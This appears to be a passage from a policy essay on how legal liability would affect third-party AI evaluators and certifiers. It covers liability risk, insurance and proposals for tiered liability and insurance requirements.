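The same threat could put even an honest small evaluator out of business. Suppose an evaluator charges $300,000 for a basic audit and faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of a court holding it liable for a $500 million disaster. Its expected liability would be $500,000, more than the fee. Insurance might not solve this, since some insurers are trying to exclude AI risks. A single $100 million judgment would exceed all the commitments that METR announced in August 2026. The victims would also recover only a small part of their losses.

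Evaluators would probably respond to liability in ways that make their reports less useful. They could refuse to assess the riskiest models, answer only narrow questions or add so many disclaimers that nobody could rely on the result. They might also exaggerate dangers, because people rarely sue over a false alarm. Large consulting firms could better afford the risk, so more of the work would go to companies that have other business with developers.

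Lawmakers could reduce these effects by matching liability to what the evaluator sells. A group that measures Heron's hacking skill and publishes its methods should be liable only for dishonesty or reckless disregard of the facts. A firm that signs a certificate with legal effect should also be liable for ordinary negligence, up to a limit it can insure. Germany already caps auditors' liability for ordinary negligence, at €16 million for the audit of a listed company. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their government takes on the liability, so injured people are more likely to be compensated.

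A certificate that gives the developer more legal protection should expose the certifier to more liability. If California ever restored the presumption of care, it could require verifiers to carry enough insurance to pay the people whose claims the presumption defeats. It should also prohibit developers from promising to cover a verifier's damages, because such a promise would remove the verifier's reason to be careful and make the verifier even more dependent on the company it was checking.
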